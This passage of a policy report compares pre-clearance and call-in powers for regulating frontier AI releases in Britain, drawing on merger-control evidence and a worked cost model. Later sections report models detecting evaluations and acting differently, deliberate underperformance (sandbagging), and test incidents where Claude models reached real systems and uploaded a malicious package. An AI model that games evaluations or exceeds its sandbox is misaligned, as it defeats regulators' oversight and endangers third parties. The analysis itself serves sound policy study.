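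According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training. For Heron that is under 2 × 10^24 operations, well below either figure. The Commission's spokesperson defended the leniency by saying that many European businesses only modify other companies' models and should not carry undue burdens for small changes. That is fair to a firm teaching Heron to draft tenancy agreements, but somebody removing Heron's safeguards would need just as little computing power. California's definition appears to leave the small firm out too, since a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount.

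A hold could stop a British company from selling a dangerous fine-tuned version of Heron, but it couldn't stop an anonymous user from uploading one, so a clearance rule would have to deal with fine-tuning when the developer first asks to publish the weights. Officials would need to test Heron with its safeguards removed and decide whether they could accept the versions other people might make from it.

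Minor updates cause the opposite problem. SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to the original training total, so that a developer can't release a model just below the threshold and finish training it afterwards. But this puts every later version of Heron above 10^26, even one that only fixes spelling errors. California and New York therefore require a new report only for a "substantially modified version", which each large developer defines in its own safety framework.

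This is acceptable when the consequence is another report on a website, but under pre-clearance the company would be deciding when it needed permission. Borrowing the EU's one-third rule would not help much, because a modest amount of training could teach Heron to use hacking software. A better statute might require a new application when a version scores markedly higher on specified tests of dangerous capabilities, loses a safeguard that was a condition of clearance, or gains a new kind of access, such as control of a user's computer. The developer would have to test every version, but officials would see only a few versions.

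In the last case, nobody retrains Heron, but in August a software company connects the cleared model to a program that lets it scan networks, write code and keep working for days. A threshold based on training compute would not cover this change because it involves no new training. *Frontier AI Auditing* avoids this gap by including whole systems in its definition, and Kumar and Manning mention that regulation could extend to companies that add such software. If Heron's own developer built the program, a condition of clearance could prevent it from launching the combination. That condition would not bind an unrelated software company, but a hold power could if Parliament let officials act against systems as well as models, and after release as well as before.

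### Staying just under the line

Merger control gives a good reason to worry about avoidance. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied drug companies that bought a competitor's unfinished project. Buyers were less likely to continue developing projects that overlapped with their own products. The economists conservatively estimated that in 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, the buyer's purpose was to shut down a future competitor. These deals were disproportionately common just below the size at which companies had to notify American authorities.

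So the companies with the most to fear from a review seem to have been the most careful to avoid one. If AI developers behaved the same way, the models just below a compute threshold would include unusually many whose developers expected problems in a review.

Avoidance might be even easier than in mergers. A company that stopped training at 9.5 × 10^25 operations would lose very little compared with one that continued to 1.05 × 10^26, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Anthropic had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4, a range that spans California's threshold of 10^26. Estimates this rough could not show whether developers were already stopping just short of a threshold, so the regulator would need a right to inspect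 training records.

The leading companies have less reason to keep a model below the threshold. If their rivals are training models with 10^27 operations, staying below 10^26 means falling behind unless their methods are far better. A second-tier company whose next model would be near the threshold anyway has more reason to do so. It could also distil a larger model, or train a smaller one and use more computing power for each customer request.

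How many developers would try to avoid the rules depends on what they would gain. Avoiding SB 53 saves a company some paperwork and the risk of a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while avoiding pre-clearance could save it from losing months of sales. Good behaviour under the American transparency laws would therefore be weak evidence about how developers would respond to a British ban.

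Under a hold power, a developer gains less by keeping a model below the threshold, because it avoids only the duty to notify. The regulator could still hold the model, but would have to find it first. Similarly, some merger authorities can review deals below their notification thresholds. Parliament could help by requiring developers to notify the regulator once a model reaches half the clearance threshold, or by letting the regulator treat a model as covered if the developer had arranged its training mainly to avoid the law.

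### Who should move the line

Officials would need to raise a compute threshold to keep the caseload manageable as developers build larger models, but lower it to keep covering the same dangerous abilities as training becomes more efficient. No single figure can do both for long. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to allow for replacing the measure itself as well as changing the figure.

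Kumar and Manning suggest automating part of this by having a regulator announce the size of the largest training run to date every three months and cover any model within a factor of ten of it. They forecast that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, although the 90% range for 2028 is 7 to 35. A stable workload would suit a pre-clearance office. But the threshold would rise with the largest model, even if smaller models had become no safer. Kumar and Manning recognise that the choice of threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute size or its distance from the frontier.

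Existing laws differ on who can change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can do so without a new act of the European Parliament. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Yet in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one. In September Ansari still gave the threshold as 10^25.

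California's Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish any recommended updates each year from 2028. The department also has broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Passing a new act of Parliament for every change to the threshold would be too slow, but a regulator that could change it alone would decide which companies needed its permission. Parliament could sensibly choose the kinds of test and let a minister change the figures through regulations that both Houses must approve. AISI could advise each year on what models of different sizes can do. Its advice should be public, with only the dangerous details removed, because a minister under pressure from the US government might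 otherwise raise the threshold and describe the change as technical.

Changes to the threshold would also need a starting date that developers could plan around. If the minister lowered the threshold in April, a model that Heron's developer had been training since January could suddenly need clearance for a May launch. The new threshold could apply only to training that began after the announcement, with an exception for urgent dangers. A hold power would not need this exception, because officials could already act on a particular model without changing the threshold.

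## Under which design do more dangerous models get released?

A regulator can miss a dangerous model by never examining it, or by examining it and failing to see the danger. Pre-clearance largely removes the first risk for the models it covers, but the second remains under both designs.

### A year of forty releases

Suppose developers release 40 models in Britain in a year and two of them are dangerous, meaning that officials would stop them if they knew everything about them. When officials test a model, they recognise a dangerous one 80% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. Each review takes 30 days, and developers can't release the model during that time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

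Under pre-clearance, officials review all 40 models each year. On average they stop 1.6 of the two dangerous ones and miss 0.4, or two every five years. They also wrongly hold 3.8 of the 38 safe models.

Under a hold power, officials review only the models that worry them. If they call in a dangerous model in time with a probability of 60%, and a safe one with a probability of 10%, they carry out an average of five reviews a year, 1.2 of dangerous models and 3.8 of safe ones. To stop a dangerous model, officials must both call it in and recognise the danger. If a review recognises the danger 80% of the time, the chance of doing both is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Officials therefore miss an average of 1.04 of the two dangerous models each year.

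| Per year | Pre-clearance | Hold power |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 40 | 5 |
| Dangerous models released | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| Safe models wrongly held | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Model-days of review delay | 1,200 | 150 |

In this example, the hold power lets through more than twice as many dangerous models as pre-clearance, but pre-clearance causes eight times as much delay and ten times as many wrongful holds. For each extra dangerous model it stops, pre-clearance adds five wrongful holds and about 1,640 model-days of delay, where a model-day is one model waiting for one day. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm a dangerous model does.

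### The break-even condition

To find the point at which the two designs are equally good, every quantity needs a symbol.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of releases that are dangerous | 0.05 |
| d | Chance that a review recognises a dangerous model | 0.8 |
| f | Chance that a review wrongly flags a safe model | 0.1 |
| qD | Chance that officials with a hold power review a dangerous model in time | 0.6 |
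| qS | Chance that officials with a hold power review a safe model | 0.1 |
| T | Length of a review in days | 30 |
| c | Cost to society of delaying one model by a day | £1 million |
| F | Further cost of wrongly holding a safe model after its review | £90 million |
| H | Harm that a dangerous model does if developers release it | Unknown |

Before anyone knows whether a release is dangerous, the probability that it is dangerous and pre-clearance stops it is p·d. Under a hold power, the probability is p·qD·d. Multiplying the difference, p·d·(1−qD), by H gives the extra harm that pre-clearance is expected to prevent.

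Pre-clearance delays every release, at a cost of T·c. A hold power delays only the share that officials review, which is p·qD + (1−p)·qS. Pre-clearance also wrongly holds a safe model with probability (1−p)·f, against (1−p)·qS·f under a hold power. Pre-clearance is therefore the better design if

p·d·(1−qD)·H > [1 − p·qD − (1−p)·qS]·T·c + (1−p)·f·(1−qS)·F

With the example's numbers, the left side is 0.016 × H. The right side is £33.95 million, made up of £26.25 million for the extra delay and £7.7 million for the extra wrongful holds. So pre-clearance is worth having if the average dangerous release would do more than about £2.1 billion of harm.

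The £2.1 billion figure depends entirely on invented costs, but the condition shows what people disagree about. Someone who expects a dangerous model to help a terrorist start an epidemic will put H far above £2.1 billion, while someone who expects a wave of small frauds may put it far below. People who agree about H could still disagree about p. If only one release in 40 is dangerous, the break-even harm roughly doubles to £4.3 billion.

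### Worse tests, better warning and partial coverage

Pre-clearance loses much of its advantage if the tests are too poor to show officials which models are dangerous, yet every developer still waits 30 days. Adding a notification duty to hold powers also reduces that advantage, because officials who know about every planned launch are more likely to pick out the dangerous ones.

| Change to the example | Missed under pre-clearance | Missed under hold power | Break-even harm |
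|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.04 | £2.1 billion |
| Tests catch half of dangerous models (d = 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.4 | £3.4 billion |
| Tests catch a fifth of them (d = 0.2) | 1.6 | 1.76 | £8.5 billion |
| Notification raises qD to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.56 | £8.4 billion |

The calculation favours pre-clearance by assuming that officials would test 40 models a year as thoroughly as five. With eight times as many reviews, the same staff would probably do each one less thoroughly. In the example, a hold power stops 48% of dangerous models, so more would be released under pre-clearance if rushed reviews caught fewer than 48% of them.

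Coverage matters just as much. Suppose a clearance law covers only a share k of dangerous models, because the rest are small, distilled from larger ones or otherwise below the threshold, while a hold power can cover all of them. Pre-clearance stops 2·k·d dangerous models a year and the hold power stops 2·qD·d. They stop the same number when k = qD, regardless of how accurate the tests are. At k = 0.5, pre-clearance would stop 0.8 dangerous models a year and the hold power 0.96.

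Developers can lower k by keeping models below the threshold, as some drug companies seem to have done with their acquisitions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) describes research in which firms arranged deals so that they avoided review. After such deals, rivals' share prices and product prices rose, which suggests that some of the deals weakened competition.

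### When American mergers no longer needed notification

The best evidence on qD comes from a change in American merger law. In 2001 Congress raised the size threshold for notifying officials of a merger from $10 million to $50 million, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). Deals between those two figures remained as open to legal challenge as before, but companies no longer had to notify officials or wait before closing. These mergers therefore moved from a system of notice and waiting to something like a hold power with no notification duty.

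*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notification. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors, which are the most likely to harm customers, rose sharply among the exempt deals but not among the larger ones. Effectively all of the rise came from companies responding to the lighter scrutiny.

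Companies also seem to have started disclosing less about their deals. Wollmann's later paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, covers more than 123,000 American mergers, almost 60% of which had no published price. After the 2001 change, the number of deals without a published price rose by nearly 50% relative to deals with one. Law firms had been warning clients that a public announcement could alert officials to a merger they might otherwise miss. An AI developer with no duty to notify could act on similar advice by presenting a much stronger model as a routine update.

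The 2019 study counted mergers and investigations but did not measure harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, pointed out that some of the additional mergers may have been good for customers, and that companies may have preferred smaller deals because they involved less paperwork. American officials blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine a year after it, too few to tell whether many more harmful mergers had escaped.

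*How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann's study of American dialysis clinics, largely answers this objection for one industry. It covers about 4,000 changes of ownership from 1996 to 2017, only half of which the companies had to report. When a reportable purchase would have left a local market with very little competition, officials forced the buyer to sell the clinic in almost 90% of cases. They almost never did so for exempt purchases, even ones that created a local monopoly. All else equal, exemption cut the chance of enforcement by about 90%.

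Patients did worse after the exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition. Survival fell by two percentage points, from 86%, and the hospitalisation rate rose by four points, from 64%. Wollmann estimates that making every purchase reportable would have produced roughly $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the authorities $10 million. That excludes the companies' own paperwork costs, which would have to be enormous to outweigh the benefits.

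If the lack of a notification duty had the same effect on AI, it would cut qD from 0.6 to 0.06. The hold power would then miss an average of 1.9 of the two dangerous models each year, which is hardly better than having no regulator. The fall would probably be smaller for the best-known developers, because their launches attract far more attention than the sale of a dialysis clinic worth a few million dollars. A launch by an obscure company that fine-tunes somebody else's model is much more like the clinic sale in this respect.

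This evidence supports notification more clearly than pre-clearance. The American law combined a duty to notify with an automatic wait, and exempt companies faced neither, so the studies can't separate the effects of the two. Wollmann concludes that officials mainly lacked timely information. A hold power with a notification duty would provide that information too, as long as the notice period left enough time to act on it.

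### Releases that never happen

The example assumes that developers try to launch two dangerous models a year under both designs, but the design may affect that number. Wollmann found that deterrence was orders of magnitude more important than enforcement in merger control, because competitors who expect officials to block a merger don't propose it. If developers took more risks under a hold power and tried to launch three dangerous models a year instead of two, officials would miss 1.56 a year instead of 1.04.

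Deterrence may well be weaker for AI than for mergers. The owners of two clinics on the same street know that they compete, but a developer may not know that its model is dangerous until someone finds out how to misuse it. Review can deter a developer only from launching models it already has doubts about.

In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting use a mathematical model to study how companies' choices affect a regulator's mistakes. In the model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and decides whether to run another experiment, apply for approval or give up. The regulator can discourage companies from submitting the worst products, but it has much more trouble screening out those just below its standard, because their developers can still hope for approval and their test results resemble those of acceptable products.

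An AI regulator should therefore expect most of its difficult cases to be borderline. The 80% detection rate in the example is an average. The rate might be nearly 100% for a model that openly explains how to make nerve gas, and only 50% for one whose safeguards usually work. If developers fix the first kind themselves before it reaches the regulator, d will be lower for the models that officials see.

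### How far pre-release tests can be trusted

Nobody can measure d directly, because that would require a reliable list of which released models were dangerous. Recent research gives reasons to doubt that it is high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current evaluation methods do not reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave. Researchers have bypassed safety training with changes as simple as putting a harmful request in the past tense. Some models that made many errors in use scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

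Another difficulty is that models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which lists two British government researchers as its contacts, explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it has recognised a test, so officials could miss a danger, which lowers d. Or it may behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, so officials could hold a model that would have behaved properly with customers, which raises f.

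The clearest evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes this as direct causal evidence, which is stronger than finding that a model sometimes mentions being tested.

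Other results are less alarming. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But when models controlled the robot, suspicion appeared in only 6% of the episodes with visible reasoning, and it had no systematic effect on the outcome. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation where refusing might be correct, but still poured a liquid as instructed.

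*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found, in eight experiments on 37 open models, that a model's ability to detect a test is separate from whether detection changes its behaviour. A safety claim based on benchmarks can therefore mislead unless it specifies which of the two the researchers measured. A regulator should ask for evidence that a model behaves the same when the test is harder to recognise, rather than assume that every model that recognises a test is hiding something.

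Tests are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. If a model breaks into a simulated hospital network, officials know it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. It may also have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in several studies. Finding a dangerous ability can therefore be good grounds for a hold, but failing to find one is weaker grounds for clearance.

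A clearance regime can respond by refusing any model whose results leave doubt. Suppose this raised d to 0.95 but also raised f to 0.5. Pre-clearance would then miss one dangerous model every ten years but wrongly hold 19 safe models every year. Placing the burden of proof on the developer would have this effect if the tests remained as uncertain as they are now.

### Learning from a model in use

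The example assumes a model can be stopped only before launch, but people learn a great deal about a product by using it. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) examine a regulator that can either block an activity at the start or allow it, see its effects and perhaps reverse it later at a cost. They find that the regulator should block the activity at the start only if it expects more harm than benefit and reversal would cost more than a certain amount.

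Some invented figures show why both conditions matter. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being worth £100 million a year to Britain for the next two years, and a 5% chance of doing £3 billion of harm a year over the same period. On average, it does £55 million more harm than good per year. If officials could never withdraw it, they should block it.

Now suppose officials can withdraw the model for free after the first year, when everyone knows whether it is dangerous. They expect to lose £55 million in the first year. In the second, they keep the model only if it is safe, which is worth £95 million on average. Allowing the launch therefore leaves Britain £40 million better off on average. If withdrawal costs money, officials pay in the 5% of cases where the model proves dangerous, so the gain disappears once withdrawal costs £800 million.

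In this theory, greater uncertainty about a product can even strengthen the case for allowing its launch, because there is more to learn from it. But this holds only if officials can detect harm while there is still time to act, and if society can bear the harm done in the first period. Neither is certain for AI. A model might do its only serious damage in a single attack, or help a criminal whose preparations stay secret for years.

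The reasoning fails for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. Officials may learn more about the danger after publication than before, but they can do much less about it. In the two-year example, blocking would become the right choice if the model were to be released with open weights, even if nothing else about it changed.

Publishing the weights also lowers qD. A review that starts just after launch can still be in time for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, but not for an open-weight one. Suppose qD is therefore 0.8 for hosted models and 0.4 for open-weight ones. At the original detection rate, a hold power would miss 36% of dangerous hosted models and 68% of dangerous open-weight ones, while pre-clearance would miss 20% of each. Pre-clearance would therefore add three times as much protection against a dangerous open-weight model as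 against a dangerous hosted one.

Companies may also make withdrawal harder on purpose. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which began to integrate WhatsApp with its own platform after buying it, making any later separation more expensive. A developer worried about a hold could similarly rush to build its model into the software of hospitals and banks, so that withdrawing it would disrupt them too. A regulator that relies on acting after release needs some control over how quickly customers come to depend on a model.

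### Approval before release or withdrawal after it

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds a stage before release in which the company pays for testing. The results make everyone more or less confident that the product is good, and people keep learning from its use after release. Under the best policy for society, the company should give up on the product if confidence falls below a low level and release it once confidence reaches a high one. Officials should withdraw a released product if confidence later drops below a level in between.

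A regulator following this policy would need more confidence in a model's safety to approve its launch than to leave it on sale. Suppose it required 95% confidence to approve a model and withdrew one only if its confidence fell below 70%. If it were 80% confident that a model was safe, it would refuse to clear the model for launch but would not withdraw it if it had already launched. A regulator with only a withdrawal power would therefore leave some models on the market that it would not have approved on the same evidence.

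In this theory, an unregulated company releases its product immediately and never withdraws it, because other people suffer the harm. If officials can order a withdrawal, the company will always do some testing first, since it gains nothing from launching a product they are about to remove. This supports the claim that a hold power can improve safety even if officials rarely use it. But the company chooses how much to test with its own profits in mind, and may launch sooner than would be best for the public.

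Approval gives the regulator control over the launch. Henry and colleagues find that approval combined with a power to withdraw does better than liability alone when a good product brings large benefits that the company can't turn into profit. They also find that in that case the regulator should set fairly lenient standards, because the company pays for the testing and a very strict standard might lead it to abandon a valuable product.

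Two of their assumptions fit frontier AI badly. The first is that test results become public, whereas AI developers keep many of theirs confidential. If a developer can hide bad results, more testing does not necessarily make officials better informed. The second is that officials can withdraw the product at any time. They cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, so all the protection has to come from the decision before release, and the argument for lenient approval is much weaker.

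### Which way officials lean

Officials can make honest mistakes, but they also have careers and reputations to protect. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that approves products and wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public. The regulator regards approval as practically irreversible, because withdrawing a product means admitting a mistake. Since waiting gives it more information, it delays approval until the benefits seem to exceed the dangers by a further margin of safety.

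Mistakes in drug regulation can lead to many deaths, whether regulators approve a harmful drug or delay a useful one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. According to Carpenter and Ting, an FDA scientist estimated that Vioxx had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. They also cite a claim that the late arrival of a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, had led to over 10,000 American deaths a year. They call this claim plausible but warn that no rigorous statistics supported it.

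Part of the problem is that the second estimate is weak. Investigators can identify people who took a harmful drug more easily than patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of Carpenter's later work published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a regulator who is vaguely uneasy about a new technology will instinctively delay or block it. But Carpenter's own theory, as Marginal Revolution's *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* (2010) summarises it, is that an agency protecting its reputation will sometimes be too strict and sometimes too loose. Patients who want a drug can put the agency under as much pressure as people who fear one.

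An official who issues a hold on an AI model has to sign an order, defend it in court and perhaps annoy the American government. If the official does nothing and the model later causes harm, the public will probably blame the developer first. A cautious official could therefore let through too many dangerous models under a hold power, although the same caution could hold back too many safe ones under pre-clearance.

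So qD depends on officials' courage as well as their information, because they may know all about a dangerous model and still fail to call it in. A notification duty would not fix this, but a duty to record a decision on every notified model might help, because an official who let a model through would have to give written reasons.

Deadlines change officials' incentives too. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the deadlines Congress had set for FDA reviews, such as six months for priority drugs. Approvals piled up just before the deadline, and the drugs approved in those weeks later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that officials had cut short their final discussions of how to manage the risks.

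The FDA had disputed an earlier study with similar findings. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their data and stood by the result. Even in their later study, the FDA had not assigned drugs to early or late approval at random, so those approved late may have been harder cases from the start.

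The finding is still a good reason to be wary of a 30-day limit on reviewing frontier models, which is far shorter than the FDA's. Under pre-clearance, tired officials might approve a model on the 29th day to avoid missing the deadline. Under a hold power, the model would launch at the end of the notice period if officials did nothing. Under either design, a short extension for cases with a specific unanswered question would reduce the risk but would delay some releases.

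In Carpenter's model, companies that submit many products can expect quicker approval, even if their safety record is below average, because familiarity reduces the regulator's uncertainty about their work. British officials would soon know the engineers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even without corruption, they might examine a start-up's harmless model for weeks and clear a familiar company's more dangerous one in days.

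### Harm before any release

Some harm occurs before a developer releases a model. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, though it called the impact minimal.

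A rule about release would not have prevented any of these incidents, because they happened while the developer was using its own models. They don't appear in either column of the example. Better tests before launch might cause more of them, since testing a model's hacking ability means letting it try to hack something. A clearance regime that demanded more tests would need rules on how developers and officials contain the model during testing.

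Pre-clearance could also prolong exposure to risks that arise before release. During the 1,050 additional model-days of delay in the example, the developer can use a finished model but the public can't. If the model is liable to escape its test environment or misuse its access to company systems, delaying its release for another month does not make it safe. Parliament would have to address these risks through duties that begin before release, such as limits on internet access during tests and prompt reporting when a model reaches a system it should not.

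## What does each design cost in delay, money and access to models?

Both designs cause delay, expense and lost access even when officials make no mistakes. Developers have to prepare files and may have to wait, and the government has to pay for staff and computing power. Meanwhile, users go without the new model, including security teams who want to use it to find flaws in their own systems. Some developers may also decide not to release their models in the UK. Pre-clearance requires paperwork, testing and waiting for every covered model, so the total burden from these is almost certainly greater than under a hold power. It is harder to tell whether pre-clearance would also drive away more developers. The risk of losing developers is ministers' main objection to any law.

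### Filing and waiting

Merger authorities review many deals for each one they stop. Companies notified the European Commission of 384 mergers in 2025 and it prohibited none, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*. The Commission cleared 370, nine of them with conditions, and handled 88% of cases under a simplified procedure for deals unlikely to harm competition, according to MLex's *EU Commission cleared 370 corporate deals in 2025* (2026).

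The American figures are similar. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted 2,006 reported deals in the 2025 fiscal year. Officials opened an initial investigation into about 9.7% of them and an in-depth one into 41 (2.1%), according to Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026). They took enforcement action in 18 cases (under 1%), according to MLex's *US DOJ, FTC issue Fiscal Year 2025 Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* (2026).

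Merger reviews can be useful even if officials rarely intervene, because companies avoid proposing mergers they expect officials to block. But most of the delay falls on harmless deals. American officials can shorten it by ending the 30-day wait early, which they did 1,100 to 1,200 times a year from 2016 to 2019. They resumed doing so in February 2025, but only 265 times in the rest of that fiscal year, so most companies waited the full period for a deal that nobody investigated.

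Ireland's merger authority, the CCPC, received 90 notifications in 2025, about as many as the number of models a British AI regulator might handle. It decided 58 cases under a simplified procedure, taking an average of 12.5 working days.

Difficult cases take far longer. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* reports an average of 15.5 months for the two in-depth EU investigations that ended in 2025, and 11.9 months for cases that ended with remedies in the first phase. The law allows at most 35 working days for a first phase, so most of the 11.9 months must have passed outside it, probably in talks before the companies formally filed. AI developers could face a similar wait under a 30-day limit if officials expected them to agree the contents of their filing before submitting it.

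Suppose a British pre-clearance regulator reviewed 40 releases a year and, like the Commission, put 88% of them through a quick procedure. If it cleared 35 within a week and held the other five for a full 30 days, the total delay would be up to 395 model-days a year, about two-thirds less than the 1,200 if it held all 40 for 30 days.

The difficulty is choosing the 35. Merger officials can sort most deals by market share, which the companies report in their filings. AI officials would have to rely on the developer's own test results and how closely the model resembles earlier ones. If they were no better at spotting dangerous models than officials with a hold power, they would miss just as many. Pre-clearance would then lose its main advantage, while every developer would still have to file.

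A review also delays a launch only if it runs past the date when the developer would otherwise have launched. The imaginary Heron finishes training two months before its planned launch, so its developer would lose no sales to a 30-day review that started immediately. But developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, and officials would want to test the version that customers will get. A company rushing to match a rival's new model might have only a fortnight between finishing its model and launching it, so a 30-day review would delay the launch by most of that time.

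Britain's own merger system gives a better idea of the burden under a hold power, because companies don't have to file. The CMA considered 881 mergers in 2025, formally or informally, according to its *Annual merger investigation outcomes*. It formally investigated 39, took four to the in-depth stage and blocked one. It formally investigated 38 of the 1,037 mergers it considered in 2024, and 56 of 848 in 2023. Over the three years, about 19 in 20 of the mergers it considered had no formal investigation.

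Developers that officials call in may fare worse than they would under pre-clearance. If every model needs a 30-day review, a company can plan its launch around it, but a company that receives a call-in notice five days before launch may already have signed up customers and bought advertising.

### Staff and computing power

AISI receives £80 million a year, while the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI, or more than £25,000 for every £1 AISI receives. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, gave the two annual figures at the Doha Forum on 5 December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The ratio is a poor guide to whether AISI could run a clearance system, because the global figure includes spending on data centres and chips, which AISI would not have to test.

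Dividing the budget by the number of models is more useful. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Centre for the Governance of AI, June 2026) covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over eight years, or about 47 a year. The current rate is probably higher, since Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Kumar and Manning's forecasts of new models above each compute threshold give two other possible workloads. The last column below assumes each review takes 30 days, the maximum under the American voluntary framework.

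| Workload | Models a year | AISI's budget per model | Models under review at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average releases by the four developers | 47 | £1.7 million | 3.9 |
| Forecast new models above 10^25 operations in 2027 | 40 | £2 million | 3.3 |
| Forecast new models above 10^26 operations in 2027 | 23 | £3.5 million | 1.9 |
| Hold power, with reviews of one model in eight out of 40 | 5 | £16 million | 0.4 |

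These sums overstate AISI's capacity because they assume it would drop all its research and only test new models. Even so, the budget does not look far too small for pre-clearance with a high threshold. Skilled people may be scarcer than money. If AISI's hundred or so technical experts worked only on reviews, about 25 could work on each of four models at a time. But developers don't launch models evenly through the year. If ten applied in the same month, each model would get about ten experts, and all ten statutory deadlines would fall at about the same time.

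Running a test can take very little time. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI found two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. Building the test beforehand takes longer, as does finding out afterwards whether the safeguards would stop an ordinary customer from doing the same. Once a model has beaten the hardest test, AISI also has to build a harder one. It would have to do so under either design, since officials need good tests for a hold power as much as for pre-clearance.

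A hold power would save less money than the table suggests. In 2025, the CMA considered about 23 mergers for each one it formally investigated, and an AI regulator would also have to read every notice to decide which models to call in. It would need specialists who could drop other work at a few days' notice. And because each hold requires an order that can withstand a legal challenge, the regulator would spend more on lawyers per review.

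Hiring would be difficult under both designs, because the regulator would compete with the companies it oversees for the same few people. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AISI's work has depended on access to talent and on developers' cooperation, and that the government must protect both.

### What users lose while they wait

The Commons committee uses OECD estimates to suggest that AI could increase Britain's annual output by up to £38 billion every year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If clearance kept Britain permanently one month behind that path, output would be up to £3.2 billion a year lower. For comparison, the 40 waits of 30 days in the earlier example cost £1.2 billion a year at £1 million a day.

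The loss is probably well below £3.2 billion. That figure uses the top of the OECD's range and assumes that a month without the newest model means a month's less progress everywhere. Most companies take far longer than a month to change how they work, and they can still use the previous model while they wait. The committee also argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. If British approval made hospitals and banks more confident about using a model, pre-clearance could make up for some of the time lost to it. A hold power might reassure them less, since most models would launch without government testing.

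Security teams have more reason than most users to object to a delay. Suppose Heron launches in the United States on 1 May and in Britain on 1 June. For a month, a criminal abroad could use it to look for weaknesses in a British hospital's network while the hospital's own staff could not. A worldwide delay would hold back both sides, but Britain can't order one. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has similarly argued that a law meant to slow AI could leave Britain without the technology it needs to deal with the risks, according to Business Quarter.

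The effect of a month's delay depends on what the hospital does with the results. The Commons committee points out that finding vulnerabilities protects services only if they can identify the affected systems and install the fixes. A hospital that already has hundreds of known flaws to fix would gain little from learning about more sooner.

Pre-clearance would impose this wait on every covered model, including those of little interest to attackers. A hold power would delay few models, but they would often be the ones defenders most want, because hacking skill is one of the most likely reasons for a hold. Both designs therefore need a way to give selected defenders early access. A hold imposed after launch can also take away a tool that customers have already built into their work, as happened to Fable's users in June.

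### What the GovAI study found

GovAI offers the best evidence on how often European rules have delayed or blocked models. Its researchers compared when 375 releases from June 2018 to May 2026 reached the United States, the EU and Britain, and used public sources to judge the reasons for any gap. In the EU, 11% arrived late or not at all, compared with 7% in Britain.

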